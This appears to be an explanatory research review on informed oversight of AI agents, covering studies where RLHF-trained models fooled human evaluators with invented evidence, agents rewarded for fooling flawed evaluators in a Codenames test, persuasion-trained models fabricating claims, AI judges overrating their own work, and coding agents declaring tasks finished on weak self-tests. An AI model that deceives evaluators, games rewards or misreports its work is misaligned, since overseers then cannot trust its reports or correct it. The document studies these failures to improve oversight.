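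Guo and colleagues' method implies, contrary to Fok and Weld, that an explanation can be useful without helping anyone check the answer, because it can direct people to something they know and the AI doesn't. For instance, a note that the AI is generally unreliable might lead a doctor to rely on their own examination. The disagreement is partly about words, since Fok and Weld count anything that makes verification easier as helpful. In practice, the method is limited because it needs cases with known answers and enough similar cases to estimate the probabilities. Guo and colleagues have to group long texts into broad clusters, because otherwise each text is unique and the ideal decision-maker appears to know every answer.

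### Predicting an agent's next action

*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an explanation helps people predict what an agent will do. It uses a simple search-and-rescue game in which an "engineer" agent clears rubble that may be hiding victims. The engineer's strategy can be to clear rubble as soon as it finds any or to explore every room first. A single move east can fit both strategies, so someone who sees only the move cannot tell what the engineer will do next.

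The researchers recorded the agent's behaviour and trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to imitate it. If the questions that lead to a move are all about unexplored rooms, the agent is probably exploring. A language model turns these questions into a plain-English explanation. The method needs no access to the agent's internals.

Twenty-nine participants predicted the agent's next action before and after reading an explanation. The odds of a correct prediction were about four times as high with the new method's explanations as without any. Participants did about as well with these explanations as with a human expert's, but they preferred the expert's. They could not reliably tell when an explanation contained invented facts. Some accepted explanations they knew did not match the agent's strategy, reasoning that the explanations could be true of another agent.

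Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations may not match the agent's actual decision process, but they argue that an explanation only has to be faithful enough to be useful. This standard is reasonable if the purpose is to work alongside a robot without getting in its way.

But predicting an action is different from judging whether it is good. A person may correctly predict that the engineer will leave the rubble and explore another room without knowing whether this will save more victims. In the earlier coding example, an executive could predict that the agent will rewrite the login module and still not know about the race condition. Conversely, someone can check a finished Sudoku without being able to predict the order in which the agent filled in the squares.

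Explanations have often failed even to help people predict what a model will do. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) asked people to guess whether a model would classify a hotel review as fake. They first practised on reviews with highlighted words, then guessed without the highlighting, because an explanation can give away the model's answer. For a simple model, they were right 54.5% of the time, compared with 53.1% for people who had practised without explanations. This was a harder test than the rescue game, where people could still see the explanation when they made their second prediction.

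Arora and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with models that estimated property prices. People could predict the output of a model that used two facts about a property, but not the output of one that used eight. They couldn't correct either model's mistakes.

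## Training the agent on the evaluator's verdicts

In Christiano's scheme, the evaluator's verdicts are also the agent's rewards, so training makes bad actions more common if the explainer misses them and the evaluator overrates them. Most experiments on presenting explanations don't have this problem, because people judge a fixed set of cases.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an evaluator with an explainer's help judges 99% of an agent's essays correctly. The other 1% are copies that the explainer can't detect, and they score slightly higher than honest work. If each round of training multiplies the odds of such a copy by 1.5, about 97% of the essays will be undetected copies after 20 rounds. The evaluator will then judge only 3% of the essays correctly, though its skill hasn't changed, so accuracy measured before training doesn't reliably predict accuracy afterwards. Retraining the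 explainer on the new essays could help, but only if someone finds out that they are copies.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens with real people. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model with rewards based on human verdicts. Asking a person about every output is too expensive, so an automatic substitute for the verdicts usually supplies the reward.

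In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the story. The researchers trained the model with two reward models, one based on human verdicts about such arguments and the other on the general preferences of chatbot users.

In the second task, a model wrote programs. Evaluators had ten minutes to judge each one and could run their own tests. In a pilot study, people wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests in the dataset.

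| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, specialized reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Human evaluators approved of the models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often after training, but the answers were barely more likely to be correct. The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs written after training and tested them slightly more, so they were not getting careless.

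Before training, the models' arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves, which gave evaluators a clue that the answers were wrong. After training, the arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence, such as statistics, was more believable. The models' programs became harder to read, and faulty ones could pass all the tests that evaluators wrote. A detector that used the model's activations did little better than chance at spotting the faulty programs, although a similar one had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write them.

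*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) found serious problems with the story experiment. The training code cut each story off after a few hundred tokens, so about 86% to 88% of the questions couldn't be answered from what remained. The reward models saw the question and the argument but none of the story. The agent therefore usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognize it, so the main thing left to reward was persuasive writing.

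The three researchers repeated the training with the general reward model, this time giving both models enough of the story. They also used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they reintroduced the missing-text problems but kept their other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. So the missing text can't be the whole explanation for the original result.

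They found that the code also cut off about a third of the programming problems, but they didn't retrain the programming model or repeat the human study. They accept that training on approval can create an incentive to mislead people, but think the original experiment exaggerates the effect.

In a forum version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues reply that many developers shorten texts to save computation. They say they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document. This makes the experiment less representative of well-run training, but closer to the situation that informed oversight is meant to fix. Rewards from a judge without the crucial information favoured persuasion, and accuracy improved greatly when both models had it.

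*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports similar effects in other training experiments. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the highest satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. In a test of advice to shoppers, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

### Rewarding an agent for fooling its evaluator

Nobody told the models in these experiments to mislead anyone. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* (April 2025) describes a harsher test, in which the agent earns extra reward for fooling its evaluator, much like the sneaky translator in the prover-verifier games. If an oversight method still works under these conditions, designers have more reason to trust it in ordinary training.

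The experiment used a simplified version of the word game Codenames. The agent sees six good words and four bad ones and gives a one-word clue. A program then guesses words in order of their similarity to the clue, stopping when it picks a bad word. The true score is the number of good words it guesses.

The evaluators were also programs, which estimated the score by asking which of two words was more similar to the clue. A reference evaluator did this correctly. The researchers gave other evaluators deliberate flaws:

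- **Lazy:** it ignores two of the six good words, so it can underestimate the score.
- **Negligent:** it ignores two of the four bad words, so it can overestimate the score.
- **Biased:** it considers all the words but treats two of the bad ones as only half as similar to the clue as they are.

The researchers compared three arrangements. In the first, the evaluator worked alone. In the second, the agent listed the good words its clue was meant to suggest, and the evaluator judged whether the program would guess them all. In the third, a separate critic also raised three objections, each that a particular bad word would come before one of the listed words. The evaluator then only had to decide whether any objection was right.

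The table shows the agent's average true score after training. In the last column, the agent earned extra reward when the flawed evaluator's score was higher than the reference evaluator's.

| Help for the evaluator | Evaluator's flaw | Ordinary reward | Extra reward for fooling it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3.29 | 3.29 |
| None | Negligent | 2.78 | 1.73 |
| None | Biased | 2.69 | 1.46 |
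| Agent's list | None or lazy | 3.11 | 3.11 |
| Agent's list | Negligent | 2.70 | 2.35 |
| Agent's list | Biased | 2.76 | 2.38 |
| List and critic | None, lazy or negligent | 2.95 | 2.87 |
| List and critic | Biased | 2.60 | 2.40 |

Even with the ordinary reward, the unassisted negligent evaluator estimated the agent's score at 4.22, when the true score was 2.78. With the extra incentive, the true score fell to 1.73, but the evaluator's estimate fell only to 4.00. During training, the true score rose at first and then fell.

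The critic almost eliminated this problem, because it could name a bad word that the negligent evaluator would have ignored. It could not correct a biased evaluator, who would still compare the words wrongly after the critic pointed them out. The researchers suggest that the errors of people with different biases might cancel out, but doubt that this kind of help can correct a bias that everyone shares.

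The game was easier for the critic than real oversight would be. Only the agent had an incentive to deceive, so the experiment didn't test a dishonest explainer. A commenter also pointed out that the critic's best move is to name the bad word closest to the clue, which is the word that determines the true score. The critic therefore can't raise a convincing but wrong objection unless the evaluator is biased. In debates about physics, by contrast, an argument could be wrong without either side being able to find the mistake.

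### Explanations tuned to steer people

An explainer rewarded for the verdicts it produces may also learn which explanations change people's minds.

Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, did something similar in two stages. Participants decided whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a text was biased or toxic. An AI recommended an answer and explained it by scoring how much each fact or word supported that answer.

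The researchers recorded the decisions of 272 people and trained a small neural network to predict a person's decision from the case, the recommendation and the explanation. The network was right 65% to 79% of the time, depending on the task. The researchers then adjusted the numbers in each explanation step by step until the network predicted the decision they wanted. These numbers started out random, so although the adjusted ones had to support the AI's recommendation overall, they contained almost nothing about how the AI had reached it.

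In one test, the researchers tried to make people's decisions unfair. In the income task, for example, they chose explanations that would lead people to judge that men earned more than $50,000 and women did not. People who saw the altered explanations made significantly less fair decisions than those who saw ordinary ones in three of the four tasks, on at least one of two measures. They rated the altered explanations about as transparent, useful and trustworthy as the ordinary ones.

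The same method could also help people. When the researchers used it to steer people towards the decision favoured by combined human and AI judgement, people became more accurate in three of the four tasks. An explanation can therefore improve verdicts without being faithful, by nudging people towards an answer that is probably right. A designer who measures only accuracy wouldn't notice that the explanation was unfaithful.

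Li and Yin studied only numerical explanations. *When AI Persuades* (2026) reports an experiment with more than 200 people in which misleading explanations of wrong AI outputs did not substantially reduce trust.

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), researchers trained language models with a reward that depended only on how far a listener's beliefs moved. On a set of cases named after the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, a model facing a "stubborn" listener invented about one claim per game before training and more than six afterwards. After training, it used false information in nearly every game, compared with 73% of games for a model trained against a neutral listener. A sceptical evaluator who can't check facts might therefore make an explainer less honest.

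### Blind spots that the agent and explainer share

An explainer made from a copy of the agent can draw on what the agent knows, as the honest persona in split personality training did, but it may also miss the same mistakes. A flaw that neither model can recognize is not hidden knowledge, so it falls outside informed oversight. It still matters in training, because an agent can learn to repeat a flawed kind of action that scores well even if it doesn't understand why.

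Today's agents are poor judges of finished work. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave coding agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the code from the one before. The agents tended to declare a request finished once their own tests passed, even if those tests missed a mistake. When asked to review a finished program without knowing who wrote it, models were right only 53% of the time. But when agents were told that a request had failed hidden tests and were allowed one repair, the share of chains they completed rose from 51% to 59%. They weren't told why the request had failed, but the hidden tests didn't share their mistakes.

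Using a different model as the explainer helps only to a limited extent, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions and a résumé-rating task. On one set of four-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company tended to share more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

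Suppose two explainers each miss 10% of flaws. If their misses are unrelated, both overlook only 1% of flaws. If the second misses 60% of the flaws that the first misses, both overlook 6%, and training would favour actions with those flaws.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after accounting for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, though the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% compared with 41%).

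A judge can be very accurate overall and still overrate its own work. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked models to judge whether programs would pass particular tests. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct. But when a program failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly judge that it passed when GPT-5 had written the program as when an unrelated model had. In a separate test of instruction following, a majority vote among judges from five model families reduced this kind of bias but did not eliminate it.

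This may reflect uncertainty rather than favouritism. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) measured how often a judge preferred its own answer when another model's was better. They then replaced the judge's answer with an equally bad one from a different model and asked again. The judge often preferred the bad answer then too, which on average accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. The judges seem to have been unsure about questions that they couldn't answer well themselves. The study used mostly older models and did not test GPT-5 as a judge. But even if its result applies to newer models, designers would still have a reason not to use a copy of the agent as the explainer, because the copy would be least reliable on the tasks that the agent gets wrong.

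Part of the leniency depends on how designers present the action, which is easier to change. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models judged an action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own earlier turn in a conversation than when a user presented it in a new one. Merely telling a model that it had produced the action did not have this effect. Designers should therefore start a new conversation for the explainer and be wary of tests that used only actions presented by a user.

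Studies of code review suggest that a mixture of reviewers may work best. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and scripts written by a Claude model. Two reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the best outside model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than from mixing models. The study is small, and Song could not verify where some of the same-model review records came from.

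Reviewing its own work can also sometimes help a model. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), it helped Codex GPT-5.5 but not Claude Opus 4.7. One plausible reason is that Claude had already checked its work more thoroughly, since it spent more than twice as long as Codex on each task.

### The cost of an informed verdict

Explainers and careful evaluators take time and computation, and training by reward can involve a very large number of actions. Dai asked Christiano how an agent trained this way could compete with agents whose rewards take fewer resources to produce. Christiano answered that the overhead is acceptable if the evaluator judges few enough actions. If an evaluation takes ten times the resources of an action, the evaluator should judge fewer than a tenth of the actions. He added that even a tenfold slowdown could be minor compared with giving up training by reward altogether.

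If an action costs 1 unit, an evaluation costs k units, and the evaluator judges a fraction f of the actions, the average cost per action is

1 + f × k.

With k = 10, judging every action raises the average work per action from 1 unit to 11. Judging a tenth of the actions raises it to 2, and judging a hundredth raises it to 1.1. When only some actions are judged, the agent has to learn from both scored and unscored actions, which researchers call semi-supervised reinforcement learning.

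Dai then questioned whether this would work as well as ordinary training. An agent that gets fewer evaluations can test fewer candidate actions, and it may come to rely on a rough internal model of which actions the evaluator rates highly.

A human verdict can cost far more than ten times as much as the action it judges. Reviewers in the CriticGPT study spent about 50 minutes on each program. If an agent writes a program in one minute, and its time costs as much per minute as a reviewer's, Christiano's rule would allow people to judge fewer than one program in 50. A person's time usually costs much more than an agent's, so the real limit would be lower.

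With a reward model trained to predict these verdicts, people have to judge only a sample of the actions. If each action takes ten minutes to judge, a sample of 20,000 takes about 3,300 hours. Judging two million actions by hand would take about 333,000 hours, but a reward model trained on the sample can score all two million without any more human work.

The reward model needs the same information that the evaluator had. Suppose an explainer names the book an essay was copied from, and the evaluator marks the essay down. A reward model given only the essay can't link the low mark to the copying. It may learn to mark down any essay in a similar style, or fail to mark down the next copied one. GopherCite's reward model received the quotation as well as the answer, whereas the reward models in the story experiment received an argument without the story. The explainer would therefore have to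 run on every action that the reward model scores, even though people would judge only a few of them.

A reward model also reproduces the evaluator's mistakes and adds its own. Training the agent on the model's predictions favours actions that exploit either kind of mistake. As the agent changes, its actions become less like those in the original sample, so designers have to reserve some human evaluation for new actions.

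Help from other models can also reduce the evaluator's work on each verdict. In the Codenames experiment, an evaluator without flaws made about 9 word comparisons per clue when working alone, 4.5 with the agent's list, and 2.25 with the critic. But the runs with help took twice as many training steps, so over a whole run the critic halved the evaluator's work compared with no help, and the list alone saved almost nothing. Each step with the critic also used about twice as much computation as a step with only the list. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* predicts a larger advantage for the critic in bigger games, because an unassisted evaluator must consider every word, while an evaluator with the critic still checks only three objections.
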